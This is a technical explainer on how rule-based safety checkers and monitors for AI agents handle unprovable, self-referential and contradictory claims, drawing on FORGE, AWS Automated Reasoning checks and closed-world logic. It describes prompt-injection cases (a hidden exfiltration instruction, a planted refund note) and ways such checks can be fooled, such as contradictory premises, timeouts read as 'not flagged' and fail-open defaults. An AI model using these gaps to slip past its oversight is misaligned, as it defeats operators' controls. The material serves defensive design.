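# Handling self-referential and unprovable inputs in rule-based AI safety systems

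## What a rule-based safety system decides, and what it means that a claim cannot be proved

A rule-based safety system is a program that makes decisions by deriving conclusions from facts and rules written by its operators. A person or another program submits a claim, such as "this request may run" or "this answer follows from the policy". The checker, the part of the system that applies the rules, allows the action or accepts the statement when the facts and rules prove that it may. Most inputs are easy to handle, but difficulties arise with claims that the rules neither prove nor refute and claims that refer to themselves or to the checker.

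Access control has long worked this way. The method is now also used for AI agents, which are language models with access to tools such as email or a payment system, because nobody can predict with certainty which tool a model will call next. Amazon Web Services (AWS) made a checker of this kind generally available in March 2026. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) describes a gateway that intercepts each tool request and evaluates it against the operator's policies. The check sits outside the agent because malicious text can override instructions inside the model, as AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* explains. A newer AWS service, Greenlight, reached preview in December 2026. It also searches the rules for conflicts and shows which past calls a proposed change would have blocked, according to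 Help Net Security's *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules* (2026).

Some checkpoints in the same position are not rule-based. *Google's semantic governance policies can block an AI agent's tool call* (Help Net Security, 2026) describes Google's version, which uses a second language model to decide, and reports a Google engineer's warning that the model's verdicts may vary. A model used this way produces an opinion with a rationale, so the question of what it can prove does not apply.

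Checkers also work on text and code. AWS's Automated Reasoning checks translate a model's answer into logic and test it against a policy. The Linux kernel has a verifier that must prove a small program safe before the kernel will run it. Proof checkers are now also used on a good deal of AI-written code. In *AxDafny* (Breen, Letson and colleagues, 2026), a language model wrote programs together with their proofs, and the checker accepted its solutions to 725 of the 782 tasks in one benchmark.

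### Facts, rules and derivations

Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, built a monitor called FORGE whose rules are short enough to follow by hand. In their main example a user asks an agent to summarise a vendor's document. The document (event v3) contains a hidden instruction to send out company data. The agent reads it, reads a sensitive internal file (event v5), and then tries to email an outsider (event v6). The monitor records five facts: v3 is untrusted input, v5 is sensitive input, v6 is an external send, v6 depends on v3, and v6 depends on v5. The policy contains these rules:

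- Tainted(e) if UntrustedInput(e).
- Tainted(e) if DependsOn(e, e′) and Tainted(e′).
- HasSecret(e) if SensitiveInput(e).
- HasSecret(e) if DependsOn(e, e′) and HasSecret(e′).
- Deny(a) if ExternalSend(a) and Tainted(a) and HasSecret(a).

The checker works forward from the facts. Since v3 is untrusted, it derives Tainted(v3); since v6 depends on v3, it derives Tainted(v6). The same two steps from v5 give HasSecret(v6). All three conditions of the last rule now hold, so the checker derives Deny(v6) and the email is not sent. A derivation is a finite sequence of statements, each of which is a fact or follows by a rule from statements before it.

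FORGE first checks whether the rules derive Deny(a) and blocks the action if they do. Otherwise, it checks for Allow(a) and lets the action run if the rules derive it. If they derive neither, the monitor applies the operator's chosen default. A checker *proves* a claim when the rules derive it, *refutes* it when they derive its negation (here, Deny(a) is the negation of Allow(a)), and leaves it *undetermined* when they derive neither.

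Palumbo and colleagues tested FORGE's rules on AgentDojo, a benchmark of attacks through planted text. Adding the rules cut the attackers' success rate from 14.1% to 0.9%, but the agents' completion rate on harmless tasks also fell, from 83.7% to 62.5%.

### Sound, complete, decidable

A checker is sound if it never proves a false claim, and complete if it proves every true one. Neither property is enough by itself, because a checker that proves nothing is sound and one that proves every claim, true or false, is complete.

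Safety engineers generally insist on soundness and give up some completeness for it. The kernel's verifier, which checks programs in a format called eBPF, is an example. In *Characterizing and Bridging the Diagnostic Gap in eBPF Verifier Rejections*, Zheng, Ji and colleagues (2026) reproduced 235 rejections from forums, bug reports and kernel tests. The program had a bug in 191 of them. In the other 44, the source code was correct, and the cause was the compiler (18 cases), the environment (14) or the verifier itself (12). The sample contains only rejections, so it gives no error rate over all programs. But it shows that the verifier's failure to find a proof does not establish that a program is unsafe, and that anyone who assumes it does will be wrong fairly often.

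Soundness is also limited because the checker proves claims about the rules and specifications it has, which may not match what their writers meant. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026), an account of AI agents writing security software with machine-checked proofs, lists defects that survived proof, including an encoder that worked for only one parameter set. In *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?*, AWS gives the example of the statement "I can submit my homework late because I have a fake doctor's note", which might be found valid if the policy has no variable for whether the note is fake.

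The third property concerns whether the checker finishes. A question is *decidable* if some mechanical procedure answers it correctly, yes or no, after finitely many steps on every input. A common but weaker property is *semi-decidability*, which means that a procedure can list every provable claim one after another. A search through that list eventually finds any claim that has a proof, but it runs on forever if the claim has none, and nobody can tell whether to keep waiting. A search that reaches its time limit therefore hasn't shown that the claim is unprovable.

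Cedar, the language of the AWS gateway, gives up general loops to make questions about its policies decidable. Without those loops, every evaluation ends. *Cedar* (Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues, 2024) also describes a sound, complete and decidable translation of policies into logical formulas for an automatic solver. An operator can therefore ask whether two policies permit exactly the same requests and count on an answer. *How We Built Cedar* (2024) reports that Cedar's developers proved termination with a proof assistant.

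### Two rules and two requests

A policy of two rules is enough to produce an input that a checker of the simplest kind cannot handle.

- Rule 1: allow(r) if requested(r) and not hold(r).
- Rule 2: hold(r) if allow(r) and not audited(r).

A request may run if it is not on hold, and a request that may run but has not been audited goes on hold. Two people in different departments could have written these rules, each for a good reason. Suppose users make two requests, r1 and r2. An auditor has looked at r2, but nobody has recorded an audit of r1, so the facts are requested(r1), requested(r2) and audited(r2). Here "not" means that a claim cannot be proved from the rules and facts, a convention that logic programmers call negation as failure.

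Only Rule 2 can put a request on hold, and for r2 it needs "not audited(r2)". The record contains audited(r2), so Rule 2 cannot apply and the checker cannot derive hold(r2). That satisfies Rule 1, so the checker derives allow(r2) and the request runs.

The same procedure fails for r1. Suppose r1 is not on hold. Then Rule 1 yields allow(r1), and since the record shows no audit, Rule 2 yields hold(r1), which contradicts the supposition. Now suppose r1 is on hold. Only Rule 2 could have put it there, and Rule 2 needs allow(r1), which Rule 1 gives only to requests that are not on hold, so nothing supports the hold. If an auditor recorded audited(r1), r1 would get the same result as r2. Until then, the checker cannot reach a verdict on r1, even though each rule is sensible on its own.

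### Unprovable claims and self-referential claims

"Unprovable" and "self-referential" mean different things, so they are not interchangeable as labels for r1. A claim is *unprovable*, in the sense that matters for a checker, if the rules derive neither the claim nor its negation. A claim is *self-referential* if it refers to itself or to the checker that judges it, either directly or through rules that lead back to the claim or the checker.

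A claim can be unprovable without any self-reference. "An auditor has looked at r1" describes an ordinary event, and the two rules and three facts neither prove it nor contradict it. An operator may treat the lack of a proof as a "no", but that is an extra assumption. Such incompleteness is easy to produce. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* points out that if a theory settles every statement in its language, removing an axiom that the others don't imply leaves some statement unsettled.

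Self-referential claims that can be proved are just as easy to find. The claim allow(r2) depends on whether r2 is on hold, and Rule 2 makes that depend on allow(r2), which is the same circle as for r1. Here the audit record breaks the circle, and the checker proves the claim. "This request contains fewer than two hundred words" also refers to itself, and it can be settled by counting. FORGE defines "Tainted" in terms of itself, but this causes no difficulty because each step refers to an earlier event and the chain eventually ends.

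Only allow(r1) has both features. A designer who bans all self-reference would therefore lose allow(r2) and the method of tracing tainted data, and would still have no answer about the missing audit.

### Gödel's first theorem and its conditions

The most famous claim that is both self-referential and unprovable is Kurt Gödel's, and people often invoke it against rule-based systems in general. Its conditions matter. A formal system is a set of axioms with rules of inference, and Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, in the form it has had since an improvement by J. Barkley Rosser in 1936, concerns any formal system F that meets three of them:

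1. F is consistent: it never derives both a statement and its negation.
2. A machine can list F's axioms, and can check whether a given sequence of formulas is a proof.
3. F contains a certain amount of arithmetic. The addition and multiplication of whole numbers, with a few basic axioms, are enough.

For every such F, there is a statement in F's own language that F neither proves nor refutes, so logicians call F *incomplete*. A formal system is complete if it proves each statement in its language or that statement's negation. This definition does not involve truth.

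To construct the statement, Gödel numbered formulas and proofs, which are strings of symbols, so that "this number encodes a proof of that formula" became a relation between numbers that F can compute. This let him build a sentence G for which F proves that G holds if and only if G has no proof in F. 1000-Word Philosophy's *Kurt Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* (2024) gives G as the standard example of a mathematical fact that a theory cannot prove. If F proved G, F could also verify that proof by calculation and so prove that a proof of G exists. The negation of G would follow, making F inconsistent. If F refuted G, F would prove that a proof of G exists when there is none. Gödel ruled out this second case with an assumption somewhat stronger than consistency, and Rosser modified the sentence so that consistency was enough.

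The result applies only to proofs in F. Adding G as a new axiom makes it provable in one line, but the enlarged system meets the same three conditions and so has an unprovable sentence of its own. The theorem can fail for systems that don't meet the third condition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of arithmetic with addition alone, which Mojżesz Presburger showed in 1929 to be both complete and decidable.

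### Why a finite rule set always reaches an end

The two-rule policy does not come close to meeting that third condition. It has four predicates (requested, audited, hold, allow), each taking one item, and a list of two items, so there are eight possible elementary statements, such as hold(r1). In general, p predicates with at most k places over c items give at most p·cᵏ elementary statements, provided that the rules contain no function symbols, which build new items out of old ones. Eight statements are too few to encode the infinitely many whole numbers, let alone proofs about them.

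For rules without "not", derivation always ends. The checker applies every rule to the statements it has, adds the conclusions, and repeats until a round adds nothing new. This must happen eventually because there are only finitely many statements to add. *Rate-Distortion Theory for Deductive Sources under Closure Fidelity* (2026) uses this argument to show that derivability is decidable for such rules. Rules with "not" keep the guarantee if they can be sorted into layers, so that each "not" applies only to something a lower layer has finished computing. FORGE has this restriction, and Palumbo and colleagues note that evaluation then ends on every finite set of facts, with a single result.

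Rules 1 and 2 violate the restriction because a checker must settle hold before allow, but hold depends on allow. If the checker recomputes its conclusions in rounds anyway, r1 goes from neither to allow, then to both allow and hold, then to hold alone, then back to neither, and the cycle repeats forever. Eight statements form only 256 possible sets, so a program can detect the repetition or check every set. Each derivation from a given set of assumptions still ends, but r1 has no stable answer, and more computing would not produce one.

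Function symbols remove this protection. The rule "number(next(x)) if number(x)", together with the fact number(0), generates new statements without end. No procedure can tell, for every program with function symbols, whether its evaluation stops. *Checking Termination of Bottom-Up Evaluation of Logic Programs with Function Symbols* (Calautti, Greco and colleagues, 2014) offers tests that recognise many of the programs that do stop. Arithmetic also causes practical problems. AWS warns that its checks may time out, or return "too complex", on constraints with exponents or irrational numbers. This is a limit of computing effort, not an instance of Gödel's theorem, but the application still gets no verdict. Checkers that judge arbitrary programs face a harder limit, because programs can do arithmetic and can call the checker.

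### Three responses to a missing verdict

The system still has to handle the input attached to an undetermined claim. It can *reject* the input, which means refusing it permanently, as if the claim were false. It can *quarantine* the input, so that it has no effect until stated conditions for release or refusal are met. Or it can *leave the claim undetermined*, returning "neither" as the verdict and passing the decision to a person or another program.

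Logic can show that the rules do not settle a claim, but not which of the three responses to choose. That choice depends on how much harm a wrong refusal or a wrong approval would do, and on who is available to review the claim, so existing systems differ. Cedar denies any request that no policy permits. FORGE lets the operator set the default. *VEPA* (Nguyen, Miculicich and colleagues, 2026) describes a guardrail that abstains when no active rule covers an event and passes the event to a fallback chosen by the operator. The paper claims no formal guarantee for that fallback. After ten rounds of learning new rules, the guardrail still abstained on roughly 11 to 20% of new events, depending on the benchmark.

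AWS's checks on model answers can return verdicts other than "valid" and "invalid". *GuardrailAutomatedReasoningFinding* also lists "satisfiable" and "impossible", and "impossible" covers contradictions in the premises or in the policy itself. The service does not block anything on its own, so the application must choose whether to serve the answer, rewrite it or ask the user a question.

Cisco's DefenseClaw, a gateway for agents, has an explicit quarantine setting. In the sample configuration in Cisco's *Policies*, the scanner for agent add-ons blocks high-severity findings and quarantines medium-severity ones, and the operator can change both thresholds. These thresholds apply to suspicious findings rather than missing proofs, but in both cases the operator decides in advance what happens after the checker returns a result.

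## Finding out why a claim was not proved

A checker can fail to prove a claim for at least seven reasons, and the repair for one often doesn't work for another. For example, someone can supply a missing fact, but adding facts won't help if two rules contradict each other. The table lists the reasons in the order in which to test for them.

| Cause | What it looks like from outside | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
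| The input does not translate into the rules' vocabulary | The checker produces no formula, or one that omits part of the text | Add the missing term, or send off-topic input elsewhere |
| The translation is ambiguous | Repeated translations give formulas with different meanings | Ask the user what they meant, or define the terms better |
| The premises contradict each other or the rules | Both the claim and its negation follow | Correct the input, or the rules if the input is consistent |
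| The search ran out of time or space | A time-out or a size error, which a larger budget may cure | Split the input or simplify the rules |
| A fact is missing | The claim becomes provable or refutable once someone supplies the fact | Look the fact up, or ask for it |
| The rules do not cover the point | The claim stays open with every relevant fact known | Write a rule |
| The claim depends on itself | The verdict flips from round to round, or stays open although a rule covers the claim | Rewrite the rules that form the circle |

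The order of the tests matters because a later test means little until the earlier ones have passed. A solver given a wrong translation will correctly answer a different question from the one intended, and a search that stopped early gives no evidence that a fact is missing.

It is also worth confirming that the checker ran. AWS's *Integrate Automated Reasoning checks in your application* warns that one AWS interface skips the checks if the developer has not tagged the text for them. The request still succeeds, and the only sign that the checks were skipped is a usage counter that reads zero.

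### From text to formulas

AWS's Automated Reasoning checks have seven possible results: VALID, INVALID, SATISFIABLE, IMPOSSIBLE, TRANSLATION_AMBIGUOUS, TOO_COMPLEX and NO_TRANSLATIONS. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts* describes the two steps that produce them. Language models first translate the user's question and the chatbot's answer into premises, which give the circumstances, and claims, which need checking. An SMT solver, a program that looks for values that make a set of formulas true, then compares the premises and claims with the policy's rules. The solver's step is mathematically sound, but the translation can contain errors, so AWS tells operators to check the translation first.

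Each policy has a fixed list of variables, such as isFullTime and tenureMonths. A question about the weather matches none of them and gets NO_TRANSLATIONS. Partial failures are easier to miss, because a VALID result covers only the part of the text that the models translated. AWS expects the fake doctor's note to appear in a list of untranslated premises alongside the VALID result.

The service detects ambiguity by having several models translate the same text independently. According to *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, by An, Bayless and colleagues, a solver then checks whether the translations agree in meaning, and the confidence score for a reading is the share of translations that support it. By default all three must agree. Suppose two models turn "2 years" into tenureMonths = 24 and the third turns it into tenureMonths = 2. The best reading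 has a confidence of 2/3, so the service returns TRANSLATION_AMBIGUOUS, along with both readings and an example of how they differ. The cause here is the variable's description, which should give the unit. AWS's *Troubleshoot and refine your Automated Reasoning policy* also describes ambiguity caused by policies with two variables for the same thing (tenureMonths and monthsOfService) and by vague questions, such as "Can they take leave?"

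Agreement between models is evidence of a correct translation, but three models can misread the claim in the same way. In *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett translate the formula back into English, translate that English into a second formula, and test whether the two formulas are equivalent. If they are not, the method looks for the step that went wrong. *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (2026) found that repeated formalisation exposed hidden ambiguities in requirements for medical devices.

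### Three satisfiability tests

A set of formulas is *satisfiable* if some assignment of values to the variables makes all of them true. Let M be the rules, P the premises and C the claim. Three tests separate the four results that concern logic:

- **Premise test:** is M ∧ P satisfiable? If not, the result is IMPOSSIBLE.
- **Claim test:** is M ∧ P ∧ C satisfiable? If not, the claim cannot be true, and the result is INVALID.
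- **Negation test:** is M ∧ P ∧ ¬C satisfiable? If not, the claim cannot be false, and the result is VALID.

If the answer is yes every time, the result is SATISFIABLE, AWS's name for an undetermined claim. An and colleagues state the conditions in terms of entailment, which is equivalent because C follows from M ∧ P exactly when M ∧ P ∧ ¬C has no solution.

The premise test has to come first. The input "I'm a full-time employee and also part-time" requires isFullTime to be both true and false. No assignment satisfies that, and adding a claim or its negation cannot change this. The same claim would therefore come out as refuted in the claim test and proved in the negation test.

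An IMPOSSIBLE result does not show whether the input or the policy is at fault. One way to find out is to test the premises without the rules. AWS's *AutomatedReasoningCheckLogicWarning* describes something similar, a separate warning for statements that are always true or always false whatever the policy contains. If the premises are consistent by themselves, either they conflict with a rule or the rules conflict with each other. An and colleagues found a conflict between two rules extracted from an airline's refund policy. One denied a refund to anyone who did not travel on a flight that operated, and the other granted one to anyone denied boarding. A passenger denied boarding on a flight that operated met both conditions, so a correct answer came back as IMPOSSIBLE. The source document listed the exceptions in a later section, and the automatic extraction had failed to connect them with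 the general rule.

Any of these tests can also time out, in which case AWS returns TOO_COMPLEX without a translation, rules or examples. An and colleagues put this result first in their order of precedence because a text can exceed the size limits before the solver starts. A verdict is sometimes still possible after a timeout. If the premises are consistent and the claim test finds no solution, the claim is refuted even if the negation test times out. If the claim test finds a solution and the negation test times out, the rules do not refute the claim but may still prove it.

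### The parental-leave rule

In AWS's standard example, the only rule is that an employee who is full-time and has worked for more than 12 months is eligible for parental leave. The table shows the tests for the claim "eligible".

| Premises | Premise test | Claim test | Negation test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full-time, 18 months | satisfiable | satisfiable | unsatisfiable | VALID |
| Full-time, tenure unknown | satisfiable | satisfiable | satisfiable | SATISFIABLE |
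| Full-time, 6 months | satisfiable | satisfiable | satisfiable | SATISFIABLE |
| Full-time and part-time | unsatisfiable | unsatisfiable | unsatisfiable | IMPOSSIBLE |

With tenure unknown, the employee might have worked for 18 months, which would guarantee eligibility, or for 6, which would not.

An if-then rule is broken only when its condition holds and its conclusion fails. At 6 months the condition does not hold, so the rule is satisfied whether or not the employee is eligible. Most people expect the result to be INVALID, but to conclude "not eligible" the checker would also have to assume that "if" means "only if".

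AWS's documentation is not entirely consistent here. *AutomatedReasoningCheckFinding* defines INVALID to mean that the claims are false, which fits the tests above. But an older page, *Validate your Automated Reasoning policy test results*, takes the policy "Employees with 1+ year of service get parental leave" and labels an answer that grants leave after 3 months INVALID. Under the formal conditions, that label is correct only if the extracted policy also has a rule that denies leave to employees with less than a year's service. The extraction may well add one, since people who write such sentences usually intend that restriction, but the operator should check the extracted rules.

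The current troubleshooting page gives the rule needed for the 6-month case, which is that a full-time employee who has worked for 12 months or less is not eligible. With both rules in the policy, the claim test fails at 6 months and the result is INVALID.

AWS suggests adding this rule to a policy that grants leave to all full-time employees. If the operator leaves the original rule unchanged, a full-time employee with 6 months' service is both eligible and not eligible, so the result is IMPOSSIBLE. For a similar conflict, AWS recommends on the same page merging the two rules into one that grants leave above the threshold. That removes both the contradiction and the denial, so the 6-month employee's claim is SATISFIABLE again. An operator who wants a definite refusal needs one rule that grants leave for more than 12 months' service and another that denies it for 12 months or less.

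### A missing fact, a missing rule or a circle

SATISFIABLE covers several of the causes in the list, so it needs further diagnosis. AWS returns two scenarios with it, one in which the claim is true and one in which it is false. An and colleagues give the example of a senior with $35.40 who wants to visit a park in the low season. A chatbot answers that this is not enough. The answer looks right because paying in the ordinary way costs $35.75, and two Claude models from 2025 accepted it. But the policy also lets visitors buy credits at a discount, and with $15 of credits the visit costs $35.34. The scenarios differ in the use of credits, which the answer did not mention.

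Comparing the scenarios is not always enough, because the solver may return any values that fit. With tenure unknown, it could return an employee who is eligible after 6 months, since the rule allows that. Filling in the open facts and repeating the tests is more reliable. If setting tenure to 18 months makes the claim VALID, a fact was missing, and the employee can supply it. When the system already knows that tenure is 6 months, no relevant fact is left to fill in and the two scenarios need not differ in anything but "eligible", so the policy lacks a rule for this case. AWS's suggested workflow sends SATISFIABLE results to the user for clarification, which would help only in the first case.

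A claim that depends on itself can look just like a missing rule. In the two-rule policy example, a user has made request r1 and nobody has audited it. When the solver is given both rules as plain if-then statements, Rule 1 for r1 becomes "if not on hold, then allowed" and Rule 2 becomes "if allowed, then on hold". If r1 were not on hold, it would be allowed and therefore on hold, so the solver proves hold(r1). But allow(r1) can be true or false, so the result is SATISFIABLE even though Rule 1 covers whether r1 is allowed. In an engine that uses negation as failure, the same problem would appear as a verdict that flips from round to round.

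AWS lists circular dependencies as a cause of IMPOSSIBLE. That happens for r1 if both rules mean "if and only if", because r1 is then allowed exactly when it is not allowed. Plain "if" produces no contradiction. Neither result is therefore a reliable sign of a circle, so the operator has to trace the dependencies between claims in the rules themselves.

### What AWS advises for each result

AWS advises applications to respond to the seven results as follows:

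| Result | Recommended action |
|---|---|
| VALID | Serve the answer and log the rules that support it |
| INVALID | Have the model rewrite the answer, using the rules it violated; block it if several attempts fail |
| SATISFIABLE | Add the missing conditions to the answer, or ask the user about them |
| IMPOSSIBLE | Ask the user to clear up the contradiction; if it persists, inspect the policy |
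| TRANSLATION_AMBIGUOUS | Ask the user which reading they meant |
| TOO_COMPLEX | Break the input into parts, or reply that the system could not verify the answer |
| NO_TRANSLATIONS | Serve the answer unchecked, or pass it to another kind of filter |

The advice for NO_TRANSLATIONS is to fail open, meaning that the input passes without a verdict. This is reasonable for small talk but riskier for relevant text that the policy has no variable for, and both produce the same result. AWS's sample code adds to the risk. It takes the most severe finding as the overall result but ranks NO_TRANSLATIONS as less severe than VALID, so an answer with one proved claim and one untranslated claim counts as VALID overall. AWS does tell developers to treat untranslated content as a warning signal, but a developer has to read the lists of untranslated text as well as the overall result to do so.

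### An auditor that can return UNKNOWN

Some checkers that are not provers also have trouble reporting their own failures. In *Blocking at the Boundary*, Liu, Han and colleagues (2026) built an auditor that reviews each message or tool call of an AI agent before it takes effect and decides PASS or BLOCK. A language model traces every part of the pending action to a source in the agent's history and judges whether the user's task justifies that use. Ordinary code then verifies the model's quotations and applies a fixed rule.

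If the model's output still fails validation after a set number of retries, the auditor records the status UNKNOWN and returns the verdict PASS. Liu and colleagues scored these cases as PASS, and there were 45 in 6,224 audits (0.7%). UNKNOWN means that the auditor did not finish, so it resembles a time-out more than an undetermined claim, and it is not evidence that the action is safe. An operator who logs only the verdict cannot tell these cases from actions that the auditor examined and cleared.

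The check on quotations is also narrow. The code accepts a quotation if its words occur in the cited source or, for quotations of at least eight words, if at least 60% of the six-word sequences occur there. A match shows that the text is in the source, but not that the text is true or that the model has interpreted it correctly.

In one of the paper's attacks, the attacker planted a note in the response to a refund request, claiming that an earlier refund had never arrived, and the agent prepared to pay another $3,612.59. The quotation from the note passed the check because the note contained those words, but the claim was false. The auditor blocked the payment because the model also found a payment record that listed the order as refunded, and judged that the conflict mattered.

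A quotation that fails the check cannot support a BLOCK, so the check can only remove grounds for blocking. When Claude Sonnet 5 audited actions by the agent Claude Code, dropping the check slightly raised the share of harmful actions blocked, from 86.1% to 87.8%, and the share of other actions blocked, from 6.0% to 6.9%.

### Is a diagnosis wasted if the system blocks everything unproved?

A designer might object that the reason a claim was not proved doesn't matter if the system blocks every claim it cannot prove, since an email that the gate stops stays unsent either way. Finding the reason also takes time. An and colleagues report that translating each answer three times takes 5 to 15 seconds on average.

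Even a gate with only two outcomes needs the premise test. If a gate uses a solver and runs only the negation test, it will count every claim as proved when the premises contradict each other. Someone who states that they are both full-time and part-time could then get approval for anything. AWS notes that its checks validate whatever text they receive and don't protect against malicious input, so an attacker could supply contradictory premises deliberately.

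The number of correct answers a system blocks also matters. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025) advertises up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses. An and colleagues tested the service on 563 question-and-answer pairs, three times each, with policies that no human had corrected. They report 99.4% "soundness", meaning that wrong approvals made up only 0.6% of all decisions. Of the service's 179 approvals, 10 were wrong. It approved just 14.9% of the correct answers, so a system that discarded everything it did not approve would lose about 85% of them.

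Many rejected answers can be repaired, but the success rate depends heavily on the diagnosis. In a test on policies from six businesses, a language model revised its answers using the checker's feedback, and the share rated VALID rose from 9% to 46% in three rounds. Within five rounds, the model repaired 83.3% of the INVALID answers and 68.8% of the SATISFIABLE ones, but only 40.0% of those with no translation, 24.6% of the ambiguous ones, and none of the IMPOSSIBLE ones. An and colleagues found that revising the policy worked better for ambiguous and untranslated answers.

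In a test on the airline's refund policy, people used the result types to find faulty variables and rules. After several person-hours of work, the share of correct answers that were approved rose from 25% to 45.5%, and wrong approvals fell from two to none. The test set had only 62 cases, and the team had used about two thirds of them while revising.

The repair rates also have a weakness because the same checker gave the feedback and graded the results. They compare one diagnosis with another rather than with a bare instruction to try again, so they do not show how much of the improvement came from the detail. They do show that an automatic rewrite is sensible after an INVALID result and a waste of time after an IMPOSSIBLE one. A system that records only "blocked" cannot tell the two apart. The objection is strongest where nobody will retry the request, rewrite the answer or correct the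 rules, but even there the gate has to test for contradictions.

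## Deciding which missing facts count as false

AWS's checks leave a claim undetermined when the rules neither prove nor disprove it. Most databases and many policy engines instead treat any unrecorded fact as false. The two-rule policy did this when it treated r1 as unaudited because it had no audit record. This convention saves a lot of work and is correct for some kinds of record, but for others it allows an action just because a record is missing. A designer therefore has to decide for each kind of record whether to use it.

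### Reiter's closed-world assumption

The computer scientist Raymond Reiter named the convention and defined it formally. In *On Closed World Data Bases* (1977), he gives the example of an airline database that lists every flight and the cities it connects. Someone who finds no entry for Air Canada flight 103 between Vancouver and Toulouse will conclude that the flight does not connect those cities.

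Let DB be a set of facts and rules. A *ground atom* is an elementary statement without variables, such as flagged(r1). The closed-world assumption adds the negation of every ground atom that DB does not entail:

CWA(DB) = DB ∪ {¬A : A is a ground atom and DB ⊬ A}

The open-world assumption adds nothing to DB, so an atom that DB neither proves nor refutes may be true or false. Another of Reiter's examples has four teachers (a, b, c and d), three students (A, B and C) and four recorded facts: a teaches A and B, b teaches B, and c teaches C. If someone asks which teachers do not teach B, the open-world answer is an empty list, because nothing proves that any teacher doesn't teach B. The closed-world answer is c and d. To get that answer without the closed-world assumption, someone would have to enter the negative facts too. This small database has eight of them, and in larger databases they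 usually outnumber the positive facts by far more.

The assumption is justified only if the record is complete. If nobody knew whether a teaches C, leaving out the entry would imply that a does not.

Adding so many negations could create a contradiction. Reiter showed that this cannot happen if DB is consistent and consists of Horn clauses, which are rules with no "not" in their conditions and at most one conclusion. To see why, treat every atom that DB proves as true and every other atom as false. If all of a rule's conditions are true, DB proves its conclusion, so the conclusion is true too and the rule holds. A prohibition such as "no request is both flagged and cleared" also holds, because if DB proved that a request was both, it would have been inconsistent before any negations were added.

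A single fact of the form "p or q", which is not a Horn clause, can make the closed-world assumption inconsistent. Suppose an incident report establishes that an intruder controls account 1 or account 2, but not which. DB entails neither statement on its own, so the assumption adds the negation of both, which contradicts the report. Every claim follows from a contradiction, including the claim that both accounts may make payments. Later versions of the assumption avoid this by adding neither negation.

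Rules with "not" have the same problem. In ordinary logic, "allow(r) if not flagged(r)" is equivalent to "allow(r) or flagged(r)". The rule alone entails neither atom, so treating both as false contradicts the rule. The layering that FORGE requires avoids this because the checker closes flagged(r) before it considers allow(r).

Closing every predicate also discards information. Reiter showed that purely negative statements in a consistent Horn database never change an answer under the closed-world assumption. If a reviewer examines request r7 and records that it is not cleared, the checker gives the same answers as if no reviewer had looked at it.

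### Negation as failure and Clark's completion

To apply Reiter's definition, a program has to establish that no proof exists. Apt and Bol (1994), in *Logic Programming and Negation*, point out that this is undecidable in general, even for rules without "not". Keith Clark (1978), in *Negation as Failure*, proposed a more practical rule that lets a checker infer "not P" if every possible proof of P fails. The checker tries each rule that could yield P, and every attempt must reach a dead end after finitely many steps. Logicians call this *finite failure*.

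Clark justified the inference by reading the rules more strongly than their authors wrote them. Suppose the rules for an atom a are "a if b₁", "a if b₂" and so on up to "a if bₙ". The *completion* replaces them with a single equivalence:

a ↔ b₁ ∨ b₂ ∨ … ∨ bₙ

An atom with no rules becomes false. The completion adds the "only if" that the parental-leave policy lacked, so the completed policy refutes the claim of the employee with 6 months' service.

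Clark showed that whatever a checker concludes by negation as failure follows from the completion. *Completeness of the Negation as Failure Rule* (Jaffar et al., 1983) proved the converse for Horn rules: if the completion implies that a ground atom is false, the search for a proof of that atom fails finitely.

Reiter's and Clark's conventions can give different results, as with the single rule "p if p". Reiter's closed-world assumption makes p false because nothing proves it. Clark's completion of the rule is p ↔ p, which holds whether p is true or false. A search that works backwards from p must first prove p, so it never ends and negation as failure gives no answer. The textbook section *Complete Knowledge Assumption* concludes that a sound procedure should not report "not p" here.

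Real policies contain rules such as "flagged(x) if linked(x, y) and flagged(y)". Suppose two accounts are linked to each other, and neither is linked to an account known to be flagged. A backward search goes from one account to the other forever. A checker that works forward from the facts, like FORGE, derives no flag for either account and stops, and can then treat both as unflagged. An operator who moves a policy from one kind of engine to the other may therefore get different verdicts from the same rules.

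### When a failed proof does not show falsehood

The most common reason a fact is missing is that the record is incomplete. Apt and Bol distinguish two uses of negation as failure. In the first, the information is complete, as in a railway timetable, where a train that isn't listed doesn't run. In the second, the information is incomplete and the program draws a conclusion it may have to withdraw. It concludes that Tweety can fly because Tweety is a bird, then withdraws that conclusion if Tweety turns out to be a penguin. A list of dangerous requests resembles the second case more than the first, because a request that isn't on the list today may be added tomorrow. By then, an agent may have sent an email that the earlier conclusion allowed, and withdrawing the conclusion won't undo that.

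A fact can also be missing because the search for a proof timed out. If the surrounding code reports the time-out as "no proof found" and a rule negates that result, the request counts as not flagged. An attacker can exploit this by deliberately making a request complicated enough to exhaust the search. The code should report a time-out as a separate result that negation cannot turn into a success.

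Variables cause a less obvious error. Apt and Bol give the rule "positive(x) if not zero(x)" with the fact zero(0). When asked whether anything is positive, most Prolog systems look for some x with zero(x), find 0, and answer no. Yet they answer yes when asked whether any particular term other than 0 is positive. In a safety system, the rule might be "waiting(x) if not cleared(x)". Once reviewers have cleared a single request, the system answers no when asked whether any request is waiting, even if others still are. Clark avoided this error by applying negation as failure only to atoms without variables.

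### How a missing entry becomes a permission

The effect of a missing entry depends on how the rule uses it. Compare three wordings:

- **"Allow if not flagged."** If nobody has flagged a dangerous request, the checker allows it. Ignorance produces permission.
- **"Allow if cleared."** If nobody has cleared a request, the checker can't derive permission. Ignorance produces refusal.
- **"Deny if not cleared."** If nobody has cleared a request, the checker derives a denial. This is safe only if something acts on the denial. A gateway that logs denials but blocks nothing lets every request through.

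In a larger policy, a designer can tell whether a missing entry could create or remove a permission by counting the "not"s between the permission and the record. If the count is odd, a missing entry can create a permission, but if it is even, it can only remove one. "Allow if not flagged" has one "not". In a gateway that allows whatever the rules don't deny, "deny if not cleared" has two, because permission depends on the absence of a denial, which depends on the absence of a clearance. If a record affects the permission by several routes, some odd and some even, a missing entry can do either.

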